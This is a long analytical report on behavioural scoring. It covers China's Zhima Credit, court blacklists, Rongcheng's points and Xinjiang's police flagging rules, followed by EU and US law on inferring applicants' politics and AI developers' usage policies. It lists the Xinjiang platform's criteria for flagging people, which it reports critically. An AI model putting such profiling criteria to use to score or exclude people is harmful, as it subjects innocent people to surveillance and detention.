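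A high score mostly saved people trouble. Rachel Botsman reported in Wired in 2017 that users with 650 points could rent a car without a deposit, those with 700 could apply to visit Singapore with fewer supporting documents, and those with 750 got a faster application for a European visa. The dating site Baihe displayed users with good scores more prominently.

Some uses of the score are easier to test than others. A car rental company can count how many high scorers fail to return the car and drop the score if it doesn't help, but a dating site has no comparable event to count. In 2015 Zhima's technology director, Li Yingyun, told the Chinese magazine Caixin that someone who played video games for ten hours a day would count as idle, while a frequent buyer of diapers was probably a parent and so more likely to be responsible. It is unclear how much such purchases ever affected the score,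 but Li was describing a judgment of character rather than an estimate of default.

The Chinese authorities were less enthusiastic than foreign coverage suggested. The central bank had invited Ant and seven other companies to prepare for licenses to run personal credit bureaus, but in 2017 an official said that none of them met the standard, partly because of conflicts of interest. In 2018 the bank licensed a single company in which all eight hold shares. In January 2018 Ant apologized for having ticked the consent box in advance for Alipay users who opened their annual spending summary, which meant that some people joined without actively opting in.

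Zhima is still more a company loyalty scheme than part of the state. No law requires anyone to have a score, and a low score carries no legal penalty. But Zhima and the state have exchanged data, because Ant agreed with China's highest court in 2015 to use the court's list of debtors.

### China's social credit system is mostly lists and records

China has no national score for every citizen that rises and falls with behavior, though many foreign reports conflated Zhima with government plans and described one. The 2014 government plan that founded the social credit system sets goals for honesty in government, business, society and the courts but doesn't propose such a score. Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates the official texts, has spent years correcting the mistake. Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee found in a 2021 analysis for MERICS, a German research institute on China,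 that the policy documents deal far more with companies than with individuals.

In practice, China's "social credit" covers regulators' files on companies, blacklists for serious violations such as tax evasion, and local experiments. Officials describe the system as disjointed. In March 2025, the central authorities issued a guideline of 23 measures. A later article on the website of the State Council, the country's cabinet, listed fragmented rules and data silos among the problems the guideline should fix.

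The blacklist that affects the most individuals is for people who fail to carry out a court judgment, usually to pay a debt. The Supreme People's Court set it up in 2013. Under its rules, the court must find, for example, that a person can pay and refuses, or that she has hidden assets, so being poor should not be enough to put her on the list. ChoZan's *China’s Social Credit System in 2025*, a consultancy's guide, describes limits on luxury travel, premium services and expensive purchases that last until the person settles. People on the list can't buy plane tickets or seats on the fastest trains. The Financial Times reported in December 2023 that 8.54 million people were on it.

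This exclusion is public rather than quiet, since anyone can search the names online and some courts have shown debtors' faces on public screens. The court must issue a written decision, and the person can ask it to correct a mistake and then appeal to a higher court. The list is designed to produce something like shared rejection, since one ruling leads airlines, railways and hotels to refuse the same person. It can also defeat its purpose when debtors need to travel to earn the money they owe.

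Even here, decisions can depend on judgments of character. The researcher Maya Wang described in the Wall Street Journal in 2017 how a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, lost a defamation case and wrote the apology the court had ordered. The court decided that the apology was insincere and put him on the list, which he discovered when he tried to buy a plane ticket. Unlike a missed payment, an insincere apology can't be verified from bank records.

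### Rongcheng's points

The popular picture does fit some local pilots, the best known of which is in Rongcheng. In 2013, this coastal city of roughly 700,000 people began giving each resident 1,000 points. Simina Mistreanu, who visited for Foreign Policy in 2018, reported that a traffic ticket lost a resident 5 points and a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act, earned 30. Drunk driving sent a person straight to grade C on a scale from AAA to D. Residents with the top grade could rent public bicycles without a deposit, got about $50 off winter heating and received better terms on bank loans. One neighborhood had added its own penalties, including one for illegally spreading religion.

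Zeyi Yang reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that under the city's 2016 rules, residents lost 50 points for spreading "harmful information" on the messaging app WeChat or blogs. One resident lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly posting letters about a medical dispute.

Points put all these things on one scale, so the city was in effect treating one harmful post as ten traffic tickets. No later event could show that the rate should have been five tickets or fifty. A lender also weighs unlike things against each other, but it chooses the weights that best predict default, whereas Rongcheng's officials simply chose theirs. This is social scoring: rating people on their social behavior or personal traits and treating them better or worse for it. (The European Union now bans some forms of it.)

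Central officials seem to have recognized part of the problem. In December 2020 the State Council told local governments to record and punish untrustworthy conduct only where a law or regulation allows it. Rongcheng rewrote its rules, and according to Brussee its personal scores are now voluntary and work mainly through rewards. These pilots never became a national scheme, but they show what a local government may do with a vague instruction to encourage trustworthiness.

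### The current national rules

The March 2025 guideline calls for a social credit system "covering all types of entities" with unified rules, according to China's State Council. Unified rules would make records more consistent, which can remove arbitrary local penalties but also make a bad record harder to escape.

A national list, updated in 2025, sets out the penalties agencies may impose for dishonest conduct. The government has also worked on "credit repair", the removal of bad records. The State Council's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025) names one website, Credit China, as the place that publishes all public credit information and accepts all repair applications, so a person or company that has put things right can at least find out where to apply. Detailed measures took effect on April 1, 2026, according to *Corporate Reputation in China*, a summary by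 the law firm CMS.

China's social credit system still has no general statute. The government published a draft in November 2022, and NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed the bill as not yet enacted in January 2026.

The closest thing to a unified national rating is for companies. The *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), which the State Council's general office released at the end of March, covers how officials should evaluate businesses. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) presents it as a way to help small firms get financing, the same argument lenders make for behavioral data.

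### Xinjiang: ordinary acts as signs of disloyalty

In Xinjiang, a region in northwestern China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, the police treat everyday behavior as a sign of political unreliability. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a policing system, separate from social credit. Its data sources include facial-recognition cameras, wifi sniffers, checkpoints, banking records and home visits, according to SecurityWeek.

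The best evidence of what the platform looked for is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organization obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to connect to the platform, and reverse-engineered it with a Berlin security company between January 2018 and February 2019. Officials used the app to collect personal details, report suspicious things and carry out investigations that the platform assigned. The app also scored them on how well they completed these tasks.

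The app listed 36 types of people to watch. Reasons for a check included:

- using an unusual amount of electricity
- rarely socializing with neighbors, or often avoiding the front door
- donating enthusiastically to a mosque
- using WhatsApp or a virtual private network, which hides what a person does online
- getting a new phone number
- driving a car registered to somebody else

None of these rules was very sophisticated, and many were simple conditions. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, someone was supposed to investigate. For high electricity use, the official chose an explanation, such as new appliances or building work, from a menu and could refer the case to the police.

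Officials detained some of the people the platform flagged and sent them to political education camps and other facilities, according to Human Rights Watch. The app's code can't show how many, but a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 gives figures for one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious that week. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to "education and training", the official term for the camps, without a criminal charge, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

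A leaked list from Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch analyzed in 2020, gives the reasons why more than 2,000 people were detained. Only about a tenth of them were detained for terrorism or extremism. One woman was detained for links to a "sensitive country" after four phone calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when researchers rang it.

The Chinese government says that its measures in Xinjiang are lawful counterterrorism. The threat was real. Attackers killed 31 people at Kunming's railway station in March 2014 and 39 at a market in Xinjiang's capital that May. Officials describe the camps as vocational training centers that kept people away from extremism, and announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. They say that cameras and data analysis are normal public safety tools and don't target any ethnic group. China's embassy in London called the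 leaked documents "pure fabrication". In 2022, the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing rejected that conclusion too.

The attacks justified looking for attackers, but they were rare and millions of people use electricity, so almost everyone flagged by a rule based on electricity use will be innocent. If the government believed otherwise, it could have released a sample of the people it flagged and counted how many did anything violent. Detaining them removed that evidence, because officials can credit the camp whenever a detainee commits no attack.

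### From "will repay" to "is loyal"

The same data can support very different claims. Eshandi counts the age of a SIM card toward a loan, presumably because people with stable lives keep their numbers. In Xinjiang, a new phone number was a reason for an investigation. If Eshandi is wrong about SIM cards, it loses money on bad loans, so it has a reason to change its model. Officials in Xinjiang had a reason to complete the check, but the app that scored them did not reward them for doubting the rule.

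Moving from "will repay" to "is trustworthy" assumes that people are reliable or unreliable in general, so that a good record in one area is a guide to others. The German shop's data give some reason to doubt this. The bureau score and the website traces predicted the same outcome about equally well, yet their correlation with each other was only about 0.1. If both followed bell curves, they would put a customer on the same side of the average just 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Lenders benefit from this difference because two different clues are better than one. But it weakens the case for reducing a person's reliability to a single number, and even more so for using that number for visas and dating.

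People have less recourse when a score is harder to test. A borrower can show that a debt belongs to someone else, or apply to a lender that uses a different model. A Rongcheng resident could look up the rules and earn points back by volunteering, but could not turn to another city government and would have struggled to prove that a post about a hospital was not "harmful".

When people are judged on their loyalty, even good conduct stops helping them. Police in Xinjiang treated avoiding the neighbors as suspicious, but a man who suddenly became sociable might only have learned what they were looking for. A court debtor in Beijing can pay what she owes and ask the court to take her name off the list, but the woman with four calls from her sister had no similar way to clear her name.

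## What the law forbids and what it lets people find out

Suppose software has guessed from the warehouse applicant's posts that she supports a small radical party, and the employer has turned her down. Her rights depend mostly on where she lives. European Union law restricts the guess and gives her ways to see it. American federal law does little to restrict the guess, and lets her see the file behind it only if an outside company compiled that file.

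### Was it lawful to infer her politics?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and some other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies. "Revealing" includes information that can be inferred, which helps an applicant who never told the employer how she votes. In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The court held that a partner's name counts as sensitive data because readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so it also covers wrong guesses about someone's party.

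From 2017 Austria's postal service, which also sold addresses for advertising, used an algorithm to estimate people's party preferences from social and demographic data. One man found out that it had rated him as having a strong affinity for a particular party, felt insulted and sued. Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing the data. He also sought €1,000 in damages. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of data protection law doesn't by itself entitle someone to compensation, but that a person who proves harm need not show that it was serious.

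Two of the exceptions matter most in hiring. One is explicit consent, which an applicant can hardly refuse freely if she wants the job. The other covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". An employer might rely on this exception if the applicant had urged people online to vote for her party. Its case would be much weaker if it had inferred her party from her comments about religion or electric cars, because she published those comments but not her political opinion.

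Dispositions such as hostility and introversion are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so an employer handling data about them only has to follow the ordinary rules, such as having a legal basis and collecting no more data than it needs.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems based on their risks, bans some practices. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's timeline of the law. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

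| Banned practice | Part of the legal test | What the ban leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting individuals by political opinion, union membership, religion and similar traits | The system works from "their biometric data", such as faces or voices | Inferring the same traits from posts, purchases or CVs |
| Reading emotions at work | The system must "infer emotions" from biometric data | Text, and systems for medical or safety reasons |
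| Social scoring | The score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or treatment "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behavior | Proportionate use of a score in the context its data came from |

The AI Act bans a program that guesses an applicant's political party from her photograph, but not one that guesses it from her comments, although language models have made comments the easier source. She has to rely on the GDPR for protection against guesses based on text. The Act's ban on emotion recognition has a similar gap. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace, so an employer may not score how nervous a candidate sounds in an interview, but it may run software that looks for anger in her emails.

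The social scoring ban covers private companies as well as governments. A city that withheld a heating discount because of a post about a hospital would probably break the ban. Hiring is harder to classify. Someone who loses a job over a joke she made to friends has arguably suffered in a context unrelated to the joke. But the ban applies to evaluating people "over a certain period of time", and an employer could argue that it assesses each applicant only once and that public conduct is relevant to the job. A vendor that keeps profiles for years and sells them to many employers would have a harder time arguing this.

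In the United States, no general federal statute stops a private employer from inferring an applicant's politics from public posts. Even California's privacy law, which lists religious beliefs and union membership as sensitive data, leaves out political opinions.

### Was it lawful to reject her for them?

Federal employment discrimination law covers race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age, disability and genetic information, but not politics, so a private employer can openly refuse to hire Republicans without breaking it. Governments have less freedom, because the First Amendment binds them. In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a state may not consider party support when it fills ordinary jobs. Federal labor law forbids most private employers from rejecting applicants for supporting a union, so using a score that marks down union activists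 could be illegal even if using one that marks down party activists isn't.

State and local law fills some of the gap. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh estimated in 2012 that about half of Americans live in places that protect some political activity or speech by private employees. The details vary a great deal:

- Washington, D.C., forbids discrimination by "political affiliation", which means belonging to or endorsing a party.
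- New York protects applicants who run for office, campaign for a candidate or raise funds outside working hours. An applicant who only posts opinions may get nothing from this rule.
- Seattle protects "political ideology", which includes beliefs that belong to no party.

Legal protection is just as uneven in other countries. France, the Netherlands, Quebec and Northern Ireland all forbid employers to discriminate by political opinion. The EU's main directive on equal treatment at work protects "religion or belief" but doesn't mention politics. Arthur Redfearn, a driver in Bradford, England, lost his job in 2004 after he was elected as a councillor for the far-right British National Party. Nobody had complained about his work, but he had been there less than a year, too short a time to claim unfair dismissal. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by four votes to three that Britain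 should have given him some way to challenge the dismissal. Parliament then removed the waiting period for claims about dismissal over political opinions. The change doesn't help applicants whom employers reject for their politics.

Even where the law protects the applicant, she has to show that her politics were the reason for her rejection. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied twice to a German company for the same post and got no interview either time. She suspected discrimination and wanted to know whether the company had hired someone else and on what criteria. The EU Court of Justice held in 2012 that discrimination law gave her no right to that information, but that a judge could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination.

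### Must anyone tell her?

Under the GDPR, an organization that gets data about someone from another source must normally tell her within a month what kinds of data it holds, where they came from and what it will do with them. An employer that scrapes an applicant's posts must therefore notify her, unless contacting her would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. She can also ask for a copy of everything it holds on her. The EU Court of Justice decided in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and an inferred label should count for the same reason. The ICO found that many British employers, under very similar rules, gave applicants only general information, which suggests that practice falls well short of these rights.

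The United States has no general duty of this kind. The Fair Credit Reporting Act instead regulates reports that an outside company sells. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, tells employers to take these steps:

1. Before ordering a report, tell the applicant in a separate written notice that a report may affect the decision, and get her written permission.
2. Certify to the reporting company that she has received the notice and given permission, and that the employer will not use the report to discriminate.
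3. Before rejecting her because of the report, give her a copy and a summary of her rights.
4. After rejecting her, send an adverse action notice, a legally required message telling a person that they were refused and on what grounds or report. It must include the reporting company's name, address and telephone number, and explain that she can dispute mistakes and get another free report within 60 days.

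A British builder would have learned about his Consulting Association card at step 3, while the employer could still change its mind. The reporting company must also show people their files, investigate disputes and follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. One sign that those procedures may be inadequate, according to the FTC's *When is an employment background screening company a “consumer reporting agency”?*, is a report that lists the convictions of someone whose middle name or date of birth differs from the applicant's.

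The Act has two large gaps for someone facing quiet exclusion. She can get the report but not the employer's reasons, and the notice must state that the reporting company can't explain the decision. The Act also doesn't apply to an employer that searches for her posts itself, however intrusive the resulting file.

### Is a match score a consumer report?

The suit against Eightfold depends on two definitions. Under the U.S. Code, a consumer report is a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on matters including a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", and that is used or expected to be used as a factor in decisions such as hiring. A consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly engages, for a fee, in "assembling or evaluating" information about people to supply such reports to others.

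Much of this fits a match score. "Likelihood of success" is a claim about personal characteristics, employers use it as a factor, and scoring is a form of evaluating. In *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), a lawyer who represents consumers argues that courts should look at what a system does rather than what its maker calls it. He adds that a tidy score makes it harder for an employer to notice that the file includes someone else's record.

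The hard question is whether the vendor supplies a report or only software that employers use to evaluate their own files. National Law Review points out that the Act also exempts reports drawn only from dealings between the person and the report's maker. Neither defense works well for a vendor that adds outside information. The Act also exempts recruiters who find candidates for employers, but they need the candidate's consent before they collect information, and must tell the candidate what is in the file within five business days of a request.

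If courts apply the Act only to scores that use outside data, vendors could avoid it by scoring only what applicants and employers provide. Applicants would still have no right under the Act to see their scores, but vendors would have a good reason not to use applicants' social media.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) briefly sided with applicants. In October 2024 it issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024–06* (2024), on dossiers and algorithmic scores in employment. According to Orrick's *CFPB provides guidance on employer responsibilities and surveillance under the FCRA* (2024), the circular treated reports on a worker's "risk level or performance" and dossiers that include collective-bargaining activity as consumer reports. The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with many other documents, and three days later published the withdrawal of a proposed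 rule on data brokers. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) objected that the circular was a unilateral attempt to overturn guidance the FTC issued in 2011.

National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) mentions CFPB guidance as possible support for the Eightfold plaintiffs without noting that the agency has withdrawn it. The withdrawal doesn't change the statute, and a judge may still find the circular's reasoning persuasive, but the plaintiffs can no longer say that the agency agrees with them.

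### Can she have a person decide?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An organization can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the result. An automated decision of this kind that uses political opinions is allowed only if the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

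Companies had a way around Article 22: one firm could compute the score and another could make the decision. The EU Court of Justice largely closed this loophole in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on December 7, 2023. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, about her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

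The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and on SCHUFA's argument the company that calculated it would have owed no explanation.

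*SCHUFA* concerned credit, but its reasoning carries over to hiring. If a manager reads only the top of a ranked list, the ranking has in effect rejected everyone else. A vendor that says its customers make all the decisions, as Workday does, would therefore have a weaker defense in Europe than in California. The judgment doesn't settle how strongly a decision maker must rely on the score. An employer that overrules the score in one case out of three might be outside Article 22, even if those cases are all near the top of the list.

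### Can she get the reasons?

American lenders, unlike employers, must give reasons for a refusal, or at least tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If a nurse's score was lowered because she shopped at one in the morning, the lender can't give low income as the reason. Since 2011 lenders have also had to disclose the credit score they used when they refuse someone.

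In the EU, the right to an explanation comes from the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she couldn't afford it. The court held that she must get an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula that she couldn't understand would not be enough, nor would a description of every step. The court suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result.

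An explanation of how an applicant could have passed can be true and still leave out the factor that lowered her score most. Suppose she scores 60 and needs 65. Two more years in her last job would have added 6 points, and deleting her posts about a union would have added 10. A company that tells her only about the two years has described a real way to pass, but she won't know to ask about the posts. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require companies to disclose the factors that lowered the score most, roughly as American lenders must already do.

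The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must hand the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who then weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking it. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority. This is a sensible compromise, but it helps only people willing to take a dispute to a regulator or judge.

The AI Act will add a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision. Unlike the right in *Dun & Bradstreet*, it will also cover decisions that a person made with the system's help. But the right depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed.

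### What applies now and what starts in 2027

The AI Act classifies systems for recruitment, credit scoring and examining visa applications as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, test their data and keep logs. Organizations that use the systems will have to put trained people in charge of them and tell the people affected that they are being used. Systems that do minor tasks are exempt unless they profile people.

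These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but a law that the EU institutions adopted on May 29 moved them to December 2, 2027. One reason, according to the European Parliament, was that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the delay solves nothing, because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive and the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Companies can fairly complain about having duties without standards, but the delay hurts applicants, who have to rely on the GDPR and the existing bans for another sixteen months.

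In the United States, most of the recent rules on AI in hiring have come from the states. California's civil rights rules have covered automated hiring systems since October 1, 2025. According to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026), if a system disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must show that its use is job-related and necessary for the business, and the vendor may count as the employer's agent. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people when they use AI in hiring decisions.

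Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but never enforced it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law's duty to avoid unequal treatment or impact forced it to build the state's ideology into its systems. The Justice Department joined the suit, and on April 27, 2026, a judge suspended enforcement, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. Colorado replaced the law on May 14 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as new California privacy rules on automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two.

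| | California privacy rules | Colorado's new law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue | Organizations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Which systems count | Those that decide without real human involvement | Those whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Notice before use | What data the system uses, how it works and how to opt out | That the system is in use and where to learn more |
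| After a refusal | On request, the output and how the business used it | A plain description of the decision and the system's role |
| A person's decision | An opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the result, with exceptions | Human review on request |

Under California's rules, a manager who glances at a red rating and rejects the candidate doesn't count as human involvement, because the reviewer must analyze the output and other relevant information. If the manager seriously weighs the score, the rules no longer cover the system, even though the score may still have led to the rejection. Colorado's test covers that case. California also excuses employers from offering an opt-out or appeal if a hiring tool only assesses ability to do the job and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A score for loyalty or "culture fit" would not obviously qualify for this exemption.

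Colorado gives organizations 30 days to send the description after a refusal, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). But applicants can't sue under the law, which only the attorney general can enforce. Until 2030, organizations get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

### Industry's objections

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued against Colorado's draft rules in October 2026. In the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The request is reasonable, because the attorney general planned to finish the rules only shortly before January and offered businesses little more than a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".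 Tech and banking groups also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two allies want stronger rules.

Under the draft, regulators would presume that a score influenced a decision whenever the reviewer saw the score and reached a matching result. Crenshaw rightly objects that a match doesn't prove influence, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. But the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that its reviewer independently examined substantial information, and only the employer has the records to show this. Without the presumption, the applicant would have to prove that the score influenced the reviewer's thinking.

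The Chamber also opposes naming the sources of personal data. Crenshaw says tracing them through chains of vendors may be impossible and could expose trade secrets, and he would list only categories such as "public records". Tracing every link may well be too much to require, but an applicant who sees only a category won't know where to send a correction, and employers already have to name the company that supplied a background check.

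One objection to disclosing scores is that people could use them to work out how a model operates and then cheat it. One person's score reveals very little about a model, though thousands of pooled scores might reveal more. For fifteen years, lenders have disclosed credit scores to the people they refuse, and credit scoring still works well enough that lenders keep buying it.

Seeing the score may not help the applicant much. Colorado lets people correct factual mistakes but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", according to the draft Crenshaw quotes. An applicant can have another woman's posts removed if the software attributed them to her. But if the posts are her own and the software labelled them "hostile", she has no factual mistake to correct and can only ask a person to look again.

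## Developers' rules and how models respond in tests

An American employer can usually guess an applicant's politics from her posts without breaking federal law, but doing it with ChatGPT may break the employer's contract with OpenAI. Companies that develop language models publish usage policies, which customers must follow to keep access. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both restrict the scoring of people, in some ways more tightly than American law does.

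A developer's usage policy binds its customers, but a recruiter can still make a forbidden request, get an answer and never hear from the developer. Whether the model answers depends mainly on its training. Researchers have begun to measure how models respond by sending them requests they should refuse.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar customers from evaluating or classifying people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". The ban includes social scoring, profiling and "inferring sensitive attributes". Customers also may not automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit and migration without human review.

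Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has looser rules on scores but more detailed rules on decisions. Customers may not rate people's trustworthiness or social behavior "without notification or their consent". If they use Claude, Anthropic's model, to screen, rank, advance or reject job candidates, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it. Customers must also tell candidates that AI produced the recommendation.

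Some of the wording in both policies closely follows the bans in the EU's AI Act, but the policies apply to customers everywhere.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring trustworthiness or social behavior | Barred | Barred without notification or consent |
| Inferring political opinions from faces or voices | Barred, since it classifies people by biometric data | Barred by name |
| Inferring political opinions from posts | Probably barred, as a "sensitive attribute" | Not named |
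| Inferring emotions | Barred at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Barred everywhere, with the same exceptions |
| Hiring decisions | Human review | Meaningful review by a qualified person who can change the result |
| Telling the applicant | No stated duty | She must learn that AI was used |

### Where the wording leaves room

OpenAI lets customers automate employment decisions if a person reviews them, so it can't intend its ban on evaluating people by "personal traits" to be read literally. A literal reading would stop an employer from asking ChatGPT whether an applicant writes clearly. Employers have to guess which qualities count as traits and which count as skills. Five years of forklift experience is plainly not a personal trait, and being a "team player" plainly is, but "communicates well" could be either. The hiring platform Talenteria, which says it uses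 ChatGPT for initial candidate screening, may or may not be following the rules, depending on what it asks ChatGPT to assess and who checks the answer.

OpenAI doesn't define "sensitive attributes" either. Political opinions are sensitive data under the GDPR but not under California's privacy law, so an American customer could claim that the ban doesn't cover them. But a broad reading would seem to forbid Lee and colleagues' experiment on guessing people's political parties, and outsiders need such experiments to find out how often the guesses are wrong. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared five developers' terms as of November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in how strict and specific they were, and that they created particular difficulties for computational social science.

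Anthropic's rules name political opinions only in the clause on biometric data. Its ban on discrimination lists race, religion, disability and several other attributes but not politics, though the word "including" leaves the list open. A customer who has Claude guess an applicant's political party from her comments about electric cars doesn't clearly break either rule. The company's guidance on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, goes somewhat further. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bars customers from having agents build profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". Politics would fit "sensitive characteristics", but Anthropic doesn't define that term.

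In the rule on trustworthiness scores, the phrase "without notification or their consent" could mean that notice alone is enough, or that the customer must both notify people and get their consent. If notice is enough, an employer could add a line to its application form saying that it uses AI to assess reliability. The applicant would then know that a score existed, which most people in her position don't know. She would not necessarily learn the score or which posts had lowered it, and she could refuse only by withdrawing her application.

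If a manager has Claude rank applicants and reads only the top of the list, rejecting the rest unread would break Anthropic's employment clause, because the ranking is a recommendation about all of them. OpenAI requires only "human review", which a manager might claim to have done by glancing at the list.

But Anthropic exempts "summarization, or analysis" that isn't itself the final recommendation. A recruiter could have Claude summarize an applicant's posts, read that she "often argues with management", and reject her himself. He could argue that he had no duty to tell her about Claude's role because it recommended nothing, even though he rejected her because of the summary. The exemption is sensible because nobody could notify every person mentioned in an AI-written summary. But it also covers the step where a label such as "argumentative" is most likely to enter the file.

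An applicant who suspects a violation can report it to either company, but she would first have to know whose model the employer used, and Anthropic doesn't require customers to name the model.

### From a ban to a condition

Anthropic's rules used to be blunter. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from using Claude to rate people on their trustworthiness or social behavior, even if those people were notified. The policy also prohibited automated decisions about whether someone was employable.

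The change on hiring is smaller than it looks. The 2023 rule covered only automated decisions, so a business could presumably let Claude advise a manager who made the choice. The current rule still requires a person to be involved, but it is stricter in one respect because the business must also tell the candidate that AI was used.

The change on scoring loosens the policy. Anthropic had some reason to make it, because a flat ban on rating trustworthiness would arguably stop a bank from screening accounts for fraud with their owners' consent, which the current policy explicitly allows. But the current wording treats a bank customer's consent the same as a job applicant's, even though the customer's means more, since she usually benefits from fraud checks and can take her money elsewhere.

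### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic and OpenAI can both relax their rules for governments. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI must review and approve any use for national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and can grant partners case-by-case exceptions to other restrictions. Even approved partners may not use OpenAI's tools for "mass domestic surveillance" or to evade oversight.

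Neither policy requires the company to publish the exceptions it grants, so a person who loses a clearance can't look up which rules applied to the agency that screened her. The word "domestic" may not help a student in Lagos who applies for an American visa, because she is neither an American nor in the United States.

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over terms like these, because Anthropic insisted on keeping limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, quotes Pentagon head Pete Hegseth accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of each person's life. A vendor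 does the same thing when it builds a profile of a job applicant, but for one person instead of a whole population.

The dispute is good evidence that a developer will sometimes defend a contractual limit against a very powerful customer. It is weaker evidence that a developer would resist screening, because an agency that used a model to vet a few thousand applicants or visa holders would not obviously be conducting mass surveillance. Hall calls the confrontation "arguably the easy case" and expects harder ones to be quieter.

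### Rules for the models themselves

Developers also publish documents about how their models should behave, which they use in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) pledges that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". It also rules out using them for persecution or mass surveillance.

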